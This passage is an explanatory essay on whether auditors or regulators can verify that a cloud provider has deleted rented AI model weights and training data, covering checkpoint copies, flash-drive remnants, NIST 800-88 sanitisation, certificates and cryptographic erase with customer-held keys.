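# Can a third party verify that a cloud provider has deleted AI model weights or training data?

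## What would have to be deleted, and who would need proof?

Many AI developers train and run their models on computers rented from a cloud provider. Those computers then hold the developer's most valuable files, which are the training datasets and the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model. When the contract ends, the provider has to delete all of these files, and sometimes a third party wants to know whether it did.

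Suppose a developer trained a model with a trillion parameters (a parameter is one of those numbers) on one rented cluster and served it to the public from another. After the contract ends, a regulator asks whether the weights and the training data are gone. The provider replies that it has deleted everything, and the regulator has to decide how much to trust the reply.

Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports one such rental, in which the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent the entire capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. That is more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (the processors, also called accelerators, that train and run AI models). SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops competing models. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that a party can first give its 90 days' notice in January 2027 on one agreement and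 in March on the other, so the earliest either could end is early April.

### What each party knows and wants

The developer, who is the customer here, wants no one else to have a usable copy. It knows which files it created, but it sees them as names in a storage account and usually cannot tell which physical devices hold them.

The provider owns or runs the hardware, so it knows the devices and keeps the logs, though it may have little idea which bytes are weights. It mostly wants to rent the machines out again. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting AI computing power to those two companies. A provider that depends this much on rental income has good reason to keep any clean-up between tenants short.

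The verifier is whoever needs proof of deletion, which could be an auditor, a regulator, a court, an inspector under some future treaty, or a rights holder whose books ended up in the training data. The verifier starts out knowing neither the files nor the devices and has to learn about both from parties with a stake in the answer. Even the customer may not help. If a court has ordered a developer to delete a dataset, for example, the customer and the provider may both prefer that a copy survives.

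### Copies that training and serving create

Training runs on thousands of GPUs are often interrupted. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's record of 466 interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model, 419 of which were unexpected hardware-level failures. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to resume, so that an interrupted run doesn't have to start again.

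Most of that "whatever else" is the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights at each step. Han and colleagues count 14 bytes per parameter in a full snapshot, of which two hold the working weights and twelve hold the optimiser state, including a second copy of the weights at higher precision. A provider that deleted every file labelled as weights but overlooked the optimiser's files would still have a complete, higher-precision copy of the model.

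A checkpoint is also more than one file. Each GPU saves its own slice of the model, called a shard, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a study of checkpointing software, describes the result as many different objects spread over many files. The system that Han and colleagues built keeps copies of such pieces in the working machine's memory, a neighbouring machine's memory and remote storage. It clears the copies in memory only once a complete checkpoint is safe in remote storage, so the routine clean-up of one copy depends on another surviving.

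Datasets multiply in a similar way. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), an account of training on a supercomputer, recommends copying the whole dataset, if it is small enough, onto the local drive of every node (one server in the cluster). Otherwise, hundreds of nodes reading from shared storage slow each other down. The same team first converted its data into tokens, the numbered fragments that a language model reads, and kept only what training needed. That cut a collection of program code from nearly 2 TB to 25 GB. Doing both creates hundreds of local copies in a format that a search for the original files would miss.

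Once training is over, the customer loads the weights into accelerator memory to serve users. Han and colleagues ran their tests on GPUs with 80 GiB of memory each. At that size, 1 TB of weights would need twelve GPUs, and every further group of twelve would hold another full copy. This memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but a GPU can pass from one customer to the next without losing power.

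Customers often serve a quantised version of the model, in which software has rounded each number to fewer bits so that it takes less space and runs faster. NVIDIA, for example, publishes a quantised version of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A quantised model is the same as the original for most purposes, but its files have different contents, so a scan for the digital fingerprints of the original files will miss them.

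Derivatives may also have to be deleted. A fine-tuned model is the original model after some extra training, and it keeps most of what made the original valuable. A distilled model is a new model trained to imitate the original's outputs, and it need not contain any of the original weights. The contract has to settle whether either counts as a copy, because inspecting a drive cannot. For training data, the difficult derivative is the model itself. Deleting a dataset does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning tries to address this problem by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used certain data.

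### Copies that the storage creates underneath

Somebody's software made the copies described so far on purpose, and the customer could in principle list them. The storage system makes other copies that the customer does not see.

The disk or storage folder a customer rents is an abstraction over many physical drives. The provider's software splits files into pieces, spreads them across drives in many machines, and keeps an index of where each piece is. The same drives hold other customers' data, so the provider cannot shred a drive when one customer leaves. A delete command typically removes the index entry first, and the pieces stay on the drives until the system reuses the space.

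Drives fail, so the system also stores everything redundantly. The simple method, replication, keeps two or three full copies on different machines. Erasure coding, which has nothing to do with erasing data, uses less space. The system might divide a file into ten pieces and compute four extra ones, so that any ten of the fourteen can rebuild the file. In the usual designs, the first ten are plain slices of the original, so a drive missed during deletion may hold a readable tenth of the file. Ten such drives, each with a different piece, are enough to recover all of it.

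Snapshots and backups can outlast the live file. A snapshot records the state of a disk at a given moment, and the system keeps every piece of data the snapshot refers to, even after the customer deletes the live file. A backup is a separate copy, often in another building, with its own expiry date.

Modern data-centre drives mostly use flash memory, which cannot overwrite data in place. It stores data in small units called pages but can erase only whole blocks of many pages. When a user saves a new version of a file, the drive's controller, a small computer inside the drive, writes it to fresh pages, records the new location and marks the old pages as stale. The old data stay there until the controller erases the block. Because each block wears out after a limited number of erasures, the controller also keeps moving data around to even out the wear, using spare capacity that the user cannot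 address.

The spare capacity can be substantial. The July 2025 public draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can access 900 GB. (NIST issued the final version that September.) User data may sit anywhere in the 1,024 GB, so overwriting every address the drive offers can miss up to 124 GB, enough room for 124 billion parameters at one byte each. Many drives have a built-in command that is meant to reach the hidden areas too, but Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that anyone who relies on it is trusting the manufacturer to have implemented it properly.

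Cloud storage customers cannot send that command because they have no access to the physical drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard think the only workable option for cloud storage may be cryptographic erase, which destroys the decryption key and leaves the encrypted data in place.

Failed drives are easy to overlook. A drive that no longer responds can't be overwritten, but its memory chips may still be full of data. Technicians remove it and either put it in a bin to await destruction or send it back to the manufacturer for repair, so any list of live devices made afterward will leave it out.

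### How big the files are and how fast they move

At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 1 TB. Moonshot's one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 is close to that at 958.52 GB, according to Willison (2025) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 TB, which is about four and a half bits per parameter.

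Training sets are larger. *The Life of a Token* (2026) uses a figure of about four bytes of text per token. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) also uses four bytes, which is enough to store a token's number. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which would take up about 68 TB at four bytes each. Real files can be more compact. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens, takes up 44 TB.

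Micron announced in May 2026 that it was shipping a 245 TB drive (*Redefining rack-scale density with breakthrough energy efficiency versus hard drives*, 2026). Downing (2026), in *Enterprise SSD roadmaps examined*, reports that 512 TB drives are planned for 2027. The copying times below assume a single network link of 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second, a common speed inside AI data centres.

| What someone copies | Size | Time over one 400 Gb/s link | Whole copies on one 245 TB drive |
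|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1 TB | 20 seconds | 245 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 31 seconds | 157 |
| Full training snapshot, 1 trillion parameters | 14 TB | under 5 minutes | 17 |
| FineWeb | 44 TB | 15 minutes | 5 |
| 17 trillion tokens at 4 bytes | 68 TB | 23 minutes | 3 |

A single Micron drive could not store the weights in 20 seconds. Overclock3D's *Micron ships the world's "highest capacity" SSD* gives the drive's top writing speed as 3,000 MB per second, so storing them would take five and a half minutes. To copy them in 20 seconds, someone could spread them over 17 such drives or send them to another machine's memory first. The same limit makes honest deletion slow, since overwriting the full 245 TB once takes almost 23 hours.

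Given these figures, a verifier has few outward signs to look for. Micron calculates that a rack can hold 720 of the drives, or 176.9 PB. The trillion-parameter model would occupy less than a thousandth of one per cent of that, so nobody would notice the missing space. The traffic from copying it would hardly stand out either, because ordinary checkpointing already sends 14 TB at a time to remote storage.

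### Three claims behind one sentence

A provider that writes "we have deleted your weights" could mean any of three things, and much of the confusion about verified deletion comes from failing to distinguish them.

The claim about the operation is that somebody carried out a stated procedure, such as a technician running a specific command on a specific drive on a specific date. The claim about the medium is that a particular device no longer holds recoverable data. This claim is relative to a level of effort, because Chandramouli and Hibbard define sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", and a state laboratory may still recover data from a drive that looks empty to an ordinary user. The claim about all copies is that no copy survives anywhere within the provider's reach.

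Proving that a deletion operation was carried out does not prove that the medium is clean. On flash storage, for example, a technician can overwrite every address and still leave old data in the spare capacity. A clean medium is even weaker evidence that no copies remain elsewhere. Suppose a technician purges drive A, which holds the customer's weights, while an auditor watches (NIST's three methods are clear, purge and destroy). A laboratory then examines the drive and recovers nothing. The claims about the operation and the medium are both true. But eleven days earlier, a scheduled backup had copied the weights to drive B in another building. The claim about all copies is therefore false, and no test on drive A could have shown that.

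The customer and the regulator care whether every copy has been deleted. A drive matters to them only because it might hold the weights. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation can correctly identify where its information is, and they put that task outside the scope of their guidance. Their assumption is a large one for a model with checkpoints, shards, replicas and local caches on hundreds of nodes.

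### The careless provider and the dishonest one

Drive B could have survived for two different reasons. One is carelessness. Perhaps everyone forgot the backup, or a clean-up script failed on three of four thousand nodes and nobody read the error message. A careless provider would like to find the leftover copy. Its records have gaps, but nobody has doctored them, so an auditor who compares the list of purchased drives with the list of purged ones has a fair chance of catching the mistake.

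A provider that wants to keep the weights can copy them at any point during the rental, then carry out the agreed deletion flawlessly while the auditor watches. It also decides what the logs record and which rooms the auditor sees. "The provider" here may be a single administrator with enough access, acting against company policy.

The risk of a dishonest provider depends on the case. Most cloud companies would lose far more if caught keeping one customer's files than they could gain from them. But some providers compete with their customers, as SpaceX does with Anthropic through xAI. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, reserving the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. In such a case, a verifier cannot rule out a motive for keeping files, and the rental might end abruptly and on bad terms, though none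 of this is evidence that SpaceX would keep anything.

Carelessness can also do harm, because nobody guards a forgotten copy. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) treats the theft of models by sophisticated adversaries as a growing risk and proposes purpose-built facilities to protect them from nation-states. An intruder who finds last year's checkpoint on a neglected backup server can take it without breaking into such a facility. A complete inventory signed by the provider is useful evidence that no copy has been forgotten, but it is worth very little if the provider means to keep one, since the people hiding the copy would also write the inventory.

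## What do sanitisation standards require, and what do they check?

Providers that want to show they wipe drives properly often cite NIST's Special Publication 800-88. Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, a post for the erasure-software company Blancco, calls the publication a long-standing benchmark. NIST first issued it in 2006, and Revision 2, by Chandramouli and Hibbard, replaced the December 2014 version on 26 September 2025. NIST writes such guidelines for US federal agencies, and others may follow them voluntarily.

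The 2014 version gave instructions for wiping particular kinds of device. Chandramouli and Hibbard removed almost all of these from Revision 2, keeping technical detail only for cryptographic erase. For everything else, they refer readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, US National Security Agency specifications, or any standard the organisation has approved. Most of the document now concerns how to run a sanitisation programme, including who is responsible and which records to keep. Their July 2025 public draft also counts "logical" storage, such as cloud storage, as a storage medium, even though the user never handles a device. The final version may differ from the draft in places.

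An organisation can approve its own standard, so a verifier cannot determine from a provider's statement that it follows NIST 800-88 which technique the provider used on which drive. IEEE 2883, a standard published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, sets firmer requirements. IEEE (2022) describes it as covering logical and physical storage, with requirements specific to each technology.

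### Clear, purge and destroy

Each of NIST's three sanitisation methods protects against a different kind of attacker. Clear protects against someone who can read the drive only through its normal interface, such as the next customer to rent the same disk. It usually means overwriting every address the user can reach. People used to overwrite hard drives many times, in some cases 39, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it adds very little protection. Anyone who needs more protection than clear provides should use a stronger method.

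Purge should prevent even a state-of-the-art laboratory, such as a nation state might have, from recovering the data, while leaving the drive potentially reusable. It normally relies on commands built into the drive, which can overwrite the data, erase the flash blocks or destroy an encryption key. Suhler, who chairs the working group behind IEEE 2883, writes in *Storage Sanitization* (2024) that a purge has to cover the drive's caches and other internal memory as well, and that nobody can read or write the drive until the operation succeeds.

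Destroy must also protect against laboratory recovery, and it must leave the medium unable to store data again. Burning, melting and dissolving a drive in acid all qualify, but shooting a hole through it does not, because a laboratory might still read the undamaged parts. Chandramouli and Hibbard also list shredding and pulverising, but recommend them only for the least sensitive data, since they may stop working as media become denser and harder. Suhler (2023), in *IEEE Security in Storage Working Group*, names only disintegration, incineration and melting among the destructive techniques in IEEE 2883.

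Chandramouli and Hibbard exclude logical storage from the destroy method. A customer's cloud disk is logical storage, so it can't be physically destroyed, and the drives that hold its data also hold other customers' data.

The organisation running the sanitisation programme chooses a method based on how confidential it judges the data to be. For moderately confidential data, NIST 800-88 (Chandramouli and Hibbard) allows the owner of the medium to use the "clear" method and accept the risk that a skilled person might recover something. In a cloud rental, the provider owns the medium. A contract that only requires sanitisation "in line with NIST 800-88" could therefore leave the provider free to use "clear" on a drive holding model weights. A customer who wants stronger sanitisation should name the method and the technique in the contract.

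### Did it finish, and did it work?

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification, which establishes whether the sanitisation technique completed successfully, from validation, which is the decision about whether the technique effectively sanitised the data.

If a shredder runs without a fault but cuts optical discs into pieces 50 per cent larger than the organisation accepts, verification succeeds because the equipment worked, but validation fails because the pieces are too large. Overwriting a flash drive can also pass verification and fail validation, because the overwrite may miss data in the drive's spare capacity.

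Verifying an overwrite or a built-in command means checking the tool's completion status, looking for errors and checking the health of the drive. The person doing the validation then considers those results and any other possible problems, such as unqualified staff, uncalibrated equipment or an unsuitable technique. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the organisation approves the sanitisation.

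Neither step normally involves looking at what is on the drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard write in the draft that sampling a drive's contents after clear or purge is unnecessary unless the organisation explicitly requires it. They present this as a change from the 2014 version.

There are decent technical reasons for the change. Reading a drive back through its controller can give a falsely clean result. *In Search of Lost Data* (Schneider, Lautner et al., 2025) explains how this happens in the memory chips common in USB sticks. After an ordinary erase command, the erased addresses read as all zeros or all ones, but the controller may postpone the physical erasure. Reading back can also fail altogether. According to Suhler, a block erase or cryptographic erase can leave the drive's error-correction codes not matching its contents, so the drive returns errors instead of data.

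Random sampling can detect old data only in locations that reads can reach, and no user address leads to a drive's spare capacity. If 1 per cent of the reachable locations still held old data, 300 random reads would have about a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one of them.

### What researchers found when they took drives apart

The best-known test of drive erasure avoided this problem by bypassing the controller. In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues reported on 12 solid-state drives. They wrote an easily recognised 88-byte pattern over the whole drive several times to fill as much of the hidden capacity as possible. They then ran the erase command, dismantled the drive and read the flash chips directly. The reading hardware cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200.

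Eight of the 12 drives reported that they supported a standard set of built-in erase commands. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the team could not tell whether the erasure had worked. Four of the other seven erased their data reliably. Two had a bug that made the command erase only the first address unless the drive's firmware (the software that runs on its controller) had recently been reset, although they did report the failure. The last drive reported success, but all of its data was intact and a computer could still open its file system.

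A technician following NIST's current approach to verification would have caught the two drives that reported a failure but passed the one that had erased nothing. A single ordinary read would have shown that the data was still on that drive. Reading back a sample of the data is a weak test, but it catches the crudest failures, so a verifier has good reason to ask for it even though Chandramouli and Hibbard do not require it by default.

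Overwriting was also unreliable. On most of the drives that Wei and colleagues could check, overwriting every address twice removed the old data. On one drive, about 1 GB of the old data, or 1 per cent, survived 20 passes. Reading that drive through its normal interface would not have revealed the leftover data. The team also put seven flash chips through a degausser, a machine that wipes hard drives with a strong magnetic field, and all the data survived.

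The results for individual files were much worse. They matter most for shared drives, where the provider wants to remove one customer's data and keep the rest. Wei and colleagues tried 13 published methods of overwriting a single file, and all of them left between 4 and 75 per cent of the files' contents on the solid-state drives. On one drive, they deleted a set of files and overwrote the free space 100 times, but could still recover at least 79 per cent of the deleted data. In a separate experiment that explains these failures, they created 1,000 small files on a drive and found up to 16 stale copies of some of them on the chips.

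The experiment tested only a few old drives, so its failure rates may not apply to the drives in an AI data centre today. But it showed that a drive can report success without having erased anything. It also showed that a thorough check is laborious, since the team had to take each drive apart. Wei and colleagues concluded that drives need built-in erase commands with verifiable results.

### Newer commands

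None of the 12 drives supported a command, then still in draft, to erase every block holding user data, including blocks the user could not address. Modern drives have commands meant to do this. Most data-centre flash drives now use an interface called NVMe. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NVMe specification refers to IEEE 2883 for the requirements of a purge.

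The NVMe standard now also partly supports verification. Suhler describes a "media verification" state, ratified in 2024, which a drive can enter after a successful sanitise operation. In this state, a read can return whatever is on the medium even if error correction fails. Arch Linux's *NVME-SANITIZE(1)*, the manual page for a common administration tool, documents an option that requests this state.

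This is better evidence than a completion code, because someone can check that no recognisable data comes back. But the controller that carried out the erasure also handles the reads, so faulty or doctored firmware could return noise and leave the old data in place. The drive may also return different data each time someone reads the same location, so a second verifier could not expect to get the same bytes as the first. Suhler explains that this prevents repeated raw reads from exposing proprietary information about the flash's reliability.

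Firmware normally comes from the drive's manufacturer, so to fake an erasure this way, a provider would have to tamper with the firmware or find a manufacturer willing to help, which is harder than editing a log. Even so, Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge that users may find it difficult or impossible to know how a drive implements its sanitise command. They suggest asking the vendor which areas the command misses, how long it takes and whether anyone has tested it. Suhler reported in 2024 that the IEEE group was exploring a certification programme, which would give buyers stronger evidence than the vendor's answers.

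Effective erase commands may also go unused. Schneider and colleagues examined 614 USB sticks sold as new, most of them ordered in 2018 from low-cost vendors in China, and recovered earlier users' data from 75 of them (just over 12 per cent). Manufacturers had probably built these sticks with memory chips salvaged from discarded devices. The main standard for such chips has included a secure erase command since 2009, so in many cases probably nobody ran it. The team found no outward sign that predicted which sticks would contain old data.

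It would be a mistake to apply the 12 per cent figure to data-centre drives, which are very different from cheap promotional USB sticks. I expect a large cloud provider to do much better.

 

### One drive, several customers

Chandramouli and Hibbard discuss a data-centre drive that holds data from several customers, one of whom leaves. The provider cannot normally use the drive's built-in sanitise command, because it would wipe the whole drive, including the other customers' data. It can instead carry out a partial sanitisation, usually by overwriting the departing customer's storage addresses with ordinary write commands.

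Suppose nine customers each have 100 GB on a 1,024 GB drive, of which users can address 900 GB. When one customer leaves, the provider can overwrite that customer's 100 GB. Old copies of the data may remain in the other 124 GB, which serves all nine customers. Data may also remain in damaged blocks that the drive has taken out of use. The single-file experiments by Wei and colleagues are the closest measurement of how much data can survive overwriting.

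Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer sanitising the whole device where possible, but consider partial sanitisation better than none. A provider might choose partial sanitisation, they say, because the drive stays in its possession, customers can reach the drive only through interface commands, and the provider trusts the mechanism. These reasons make sense if the concern is that the next customer will read the old data. But if the verifier suspects the provider itself, the provider's continued possession of the drive adds to the risk.

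The customer cannot sanitise the storage in the provider's place. NVM Express (2024), the body that maintains the NVMe specifications, describes a feature that lets a cloud "landlord" divide physical storage into units and export them to tenants, but the specification prohibits sanitise commands on the exported units.

Suhler describes work on a narrower command that would sanitise one namespace, a separately addressed portion of a drive, while other customers go on using theirs. Customers share some of the drive's internal memory, so the command must not erase it. Cryptographic erase can remove one namespace's data even when they are mixed with other customers' data, if encryption was on from the start and every copy of the key is gone.

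### What a certificate records

Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend completing a certificate for each device after sanitisation, although an organisation may skip this for large batches of devices with data of very low confidentiality. A full certificate identifies the device by manufacturer, model and serial number. It lists the sanitisation method, technique, tool and tool version, how staff verified the result and, if known, where the device went next. The person who did the verification and validation signs it, with the date, location and contact details.

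None of the certificate's required fields describes the data, so a regulator holding 4,000 certificates would need the provider's own storage records to tell which drives had contained the weights. Information about backups, including where they are, is optional. In the earlier example, a certificate for drive A could be accurate and complete without mentioning the backup on drive B.

Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that if an organisation keeps good records only where it sanitises devices, those records can show that specific devices went through the process, but not whether all of them did. They recommend also recording each device when it enters the organisation and when it leaves the place where it was last used. If the provider's records show 4,100 drives arriving but only 4,000 certificates, the verifier knows to ask about the 100 drives without certificates.

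This kind of reconciliation is probably the guidelines' most useful check for catching a careless provider, though not a dishonest one. The provider's own staff sign the certificates, so a verifier can trust the certificates more if someone independent later tests some of the drives.

### The cloud standard is unfinished

The IEEE working group has a separate project for the cloud, P2883.2. Suhler listed it as current work in 2023, and Chandramouli and colleagues still listed it as under development in January 2026. IEEE describes it as a recommended practice for people who build virtualised and cloud storage systems. It will cover storage shared by several customers, self-encrypting devices and storage that the host computer encrypts.

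P2883.2 is unfinished and will offer recommendations, which a provider could depart from without breaching a requirement. IEEE's description limits it to systems with file and block interfaces. Many AI developers keep datasets and checkpoints in object storage, which has a third type of interface and which NIST's draft names as an example of logical storage.

The group is also revising IEEE 2883 and writing another standard, P3406, on how to implement purge and destruction. The January 2026 presentation by Chandramouli and colleagues lists open questions, including whether resistance to advanced laboratory techniques should remain the threshold for a purge. Another is "What constitutes 'proof' of sanitization?" So the people writing the standards have yet to define the proof of deletion that a regulator might demand from a provider.

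### Whose problem the standards solve

The standards deal most directly with the claim that a deletion operation was carried out, since completion reports and certificates are evidence that someone ran a stated technique on a stated device. They also address the claim that the data can't be recovered from that device. Purge and destroy set a demanding target, and validation is a judgement about whether the organisation has met it. For a purge, that judgement usually depends on the manufacturer having implemented the command correctly. The standards do not address the claim that all copies have been deleted, because they start from a device that somebody has already identified.

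This makes sense because Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote for an organisation that has sensitive data on its own equipment and wants to reuse, sell or discard that equipment without leaking anything. Such an organisation has no reason to deceive itself. The draft assigns responsibilities to its managers, system owners, security officers, records staff and users, who all share the aim of preventing leaks.

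A cloud rental splits these roles between two companies. The customer owns the information and the provider owns the system. An outside verifier has no role in the scheme, so the contract has to create one. It could require purge by a named technique, a register of every drive from the day it arrives, and the sampling that NIST leaves optional. It could also let the verifier choose a few drives at random and send them to a laboratory that reads the chips directly, as Wei and colleagues did. The provider would lose those drives, a small loss out of several thousand.

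## When does destroying the encryption key count as destroying the data?

Examining one drive's chips in a laboratory can't show whether a backup in another building has been erased. Destroying an encryption key can make the data on both drives unreadable, along with data on drives nobody remembered to list, as long as the drives hold only data encrypted with that key. This makes cryptographic erase useful for cloud storage, where there may be no other workable way to purge data. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise organisations to understand their purge options before storing anything sensitive in the cloud. For an AI developer, that means settling who holds the keys before uploading any checkpoints.

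### How it works

Encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the key. The drive or storage service encrypts the data with a media encryption key, typically 256 bits long. It then encrypts, or "wraps", that key with a second one, the key-encryption key. The system can store the wrapped media key beside the data, but keeps the key-encryption key somewhere safer.

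To read a file, the system unwraps the media key and uses it to decrypt the data. To erase the file, someone destroys every copy of the media key or every copy of the key that wraps it. In the second case, the wrapped media key remains, but nobody can unwrap it. One key-encryption key can wrap thousands of media keys, so destroying 32 bytes can make a petabyte unreadable. Chandramouli and Hibbard say the erasure takes a fraction of a second.

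Destroying the key leaves the ciphertext in place, and the data is only as hard to recover as the weaker of the key and the encryption algorithm. Nobody can try all 10^77 or so possible values of a 256-bit key, but anyone who keeps the ciphertext could read it if a serious flaw in the algorithm were found. By then the weights of an old model may be worth little, but exposing personal data from a training set could still harm people.

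*A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) introduced the idea of deleting data by destroying its key, so that users could delete a file from backup tapes without having to find and mount them. The system encrypts each file with its own random key before writing it to tape, and "forgets" the key when the user wants the file deleted.

Backing up the keys was the hard part. Without a backup, a disk crash would make every tape useless, but a readable copy of the keys on tape would let someone undo any deletion. Boneh and Lipton therefore encrypt the key file with a master key, which the system replaces at every backup, and nobody may keep the old one. If a site makes daily backups, a deleted file becomes unrecoverable within 24 hours of being deleted. Until then, its key can still be recovered from an older backup. A verifier should likewise ask how long a modern key service keeps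 backups of a deleted key.

Tim May, a participant in the cypherpunks mailing list, objected that keys are data too, so relying on key destruction only moves the problem from one set of data to another. In the same message, quoted in *Re: "Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers* (1996), he suspected that many internet providers would keep backups of the disk that held the keys.

May was right that the problem moves, but it moves to the key, which is much smaller than the data. A careless provider can keep track of a few keys in a dedicated device more easily than terabytes spread over thousands of drives. But cryptographic erase also makes cheating easier for a dishonest provider. Hiding a copy of the weights takes a terabyte of storage, while a key is short enough to write on a piece of paper. The provider can even keep the ciphertext openly, since the method leaves it in place.

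### What has to be true first

Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erase if sensitive data was stored on a device before encryption was turned on, unless the device was sanitised in between. They advise the same if nobody knows whether this happened. On a flash drive, encrypting an existing file can leave an unencrypted copy in stale pages, and destroying the key does not erase that copy.

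All copies of the data must also have been encrypted before storage, and whoever erases the data must destroy every copy of the key, including backups and any copy in escrow (held by someone else for safekeeping). If they erase the data by destroying a wrapping key, no unwrapped copy of the media key can remain.

According to NIST's announcement, the final version of Chandramouli and Hibbard's guidelines clarifies when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable". Their July 2025 draft asks for high confidence about where and how keys were stored and managed outside the device. This requirement makes sense for an organisation wiping its own drives, because someone could use a key stored elsewhere to recover the data. A customer who distrusts the provider, however, would rather have the key outside the provider's reach.

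How the key was generated also matters. The draft tells users to check the quality of the random numbers used to generate it. If a provider derived all its supposedly random keys from one secret number, the keys would still pass any ordinary statistical test, but the provider could destroy one in front of an auditor and recompute it later. A verifier therefore needs evidence about the device that generated the key as well as the device that destroyed it.

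Inspecting the drive afterward can reveal a failure if old data is still readable, but it can't confirm that every copy of the key is gone, because ciphertext looks the same whether or not somebody still has the key. Chandramouli and Hibbard accept that assurance has to come from examining how the device works. They suggest that manufacturers publish a statement covering details such as which areas the drive encrypts and how it destroys keys.

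According to a sample statement for a fictional Acme hard drive, if the drive finds a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that location, continues, and reports success if the operation otherwise worked. A verifier should ask whether a laboratory could still read the old key from the defective spot.

### Which copies a key covers

In the earlier example, a technician purged drive A, but a backup of the weights survived on drive B. Whether destroying a key would also have made the backup unreadable depends on where the weights were encrypted.

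Suppose each drive encrypts its contents with its own key. When backup software copies the weights from drive A to drive B, drive A decrypts them and drive B encrypts them again with a different key. Destroying drive A's key therefore leaves the backup readable. But if the storage service encrypts the weights with one key before sending them to any drive, and the backup copies the ciphertext, destroying that key makes the weights unreadable on both drives. It does the same for replicas, stale pages in spare capacity and failed drives awaiting repair.

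A verifier needs to know which key protects which copies and whether the customer's data has its own key. If several customers share a key, the provider cannot destroy it when the first of them leaves, because the others still need it. A provider's statement that it encrypts all data at rest does not establish either point.

### Who holds the key

Cloud customers can choose among three broad arrangements for managing encryption keys. In the simplest, the provider creates and manages the keys. In the second, the customer controls a key, usually called a customer-managed key, inside the provider's key service. In the third, the customer or a company it appoints holds the key-encryption key outside the provider's systems.

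| Where the key is | Who can destroy it | Who could have copied it | What a verifier could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the provider | The provider | The provider | The provider's key logs and the security validation of its hardware |
| In the provider's key service, under the customer's control | The customer gives the order and the service carries it out | The provider, if the service can export or back up keys | The same, plus the customer's record of the order and the service's reply |
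| Outside the provider | The outside holder | The holder; the provider could copy any media key the holder unwraps for it | The holder's log of unwrapping requests, its hardware and its record of the destruction |

If the provider holds the keys, cryptographic erase makes deletion faster and more thorough but gives an outsider little new evidence, because the same company has the ciphertext, the keys and the logs.

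With a "customer-managed" key, the customer can usually tell the provider who may use the key and when to delete it, but does not hold the key itself. The key normally sits in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device designed to use keys without releasing them. The module is a real obstacle to a rogue administrator, but a weaker one to a provider that designs it or controls its software. Any log entry recording the key's deletion is also the provider's own account.

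A verifier can at least check whether the module has been validated under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware and software. Chandramouli and Hibbard require federal agencies to use validated modules, and NIST publishes lists of them. Validation is evidence about a product's design, but it doesn't show what a provider did with a particular key.

Some services let the customer generate and import the key, which removes the doubt about its randomness. The customer must then also destroy its own copy.

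A customer that holds the key outside the provider's systems can make the stored ciphertext unreadable by destroying the key, even if the provider doesn't cooperate. But a customer that wants to keep the data can claim to have destroyed the key and keep a copy. Boneh and Lipton saw a related problem with letting the owner hold the keys, since a court could force the owner to reveal them. They wanted deleted data to be unreadable even to its owner.

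One answer is to give the key to somebody with no interest in the data. Perlman, in *File System Design with Assured Delete*, proposed an "ephemerizer", a minimally trusted third party that keeps temporary keys and destroys them at the right time. She argued that a specialist should do this because it is difficult to keep a key reliably for a while and then destroy every copy.

Boneh and Lipton went further and split the job of keeping the master key among several servers. With five servers and a threshold of three, any three can together recover the current master key. Two servers that dishonestly keep old keys still cannot recover an old master key, and if two crash, the customer can still restore its files. A regulator could choose some of the servers, so that neither the customer nor the provider controlled enough of them to recover an old key. This protects only against recovery through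 the servers, because the computer that first created the key had all of it and could have saved a copy.

### Weights under the customer's own key

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model keeps a key-encryption key in a security module at its own office. The provider's storage service encrypts each 14 TB checkpoint with a new media key, has the office module wrap that key, and stores the wrapped key beside the checkpoint.

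A hardware fault stops the training run. To resume, the provider's servers send the wrapped key to the office module, which logs the request and returns the media key. The servers decrypt the checkpoint and load it into the accelerators. The weights are now in plaintext in accelerator memory and probably in the servers' ordinary memory. The media key is in the memory of the machines that decrypted the checkpoint. To save time, the training software also writes its next checkpoint to the cluster's local drives, which encrypt it with their own keys.

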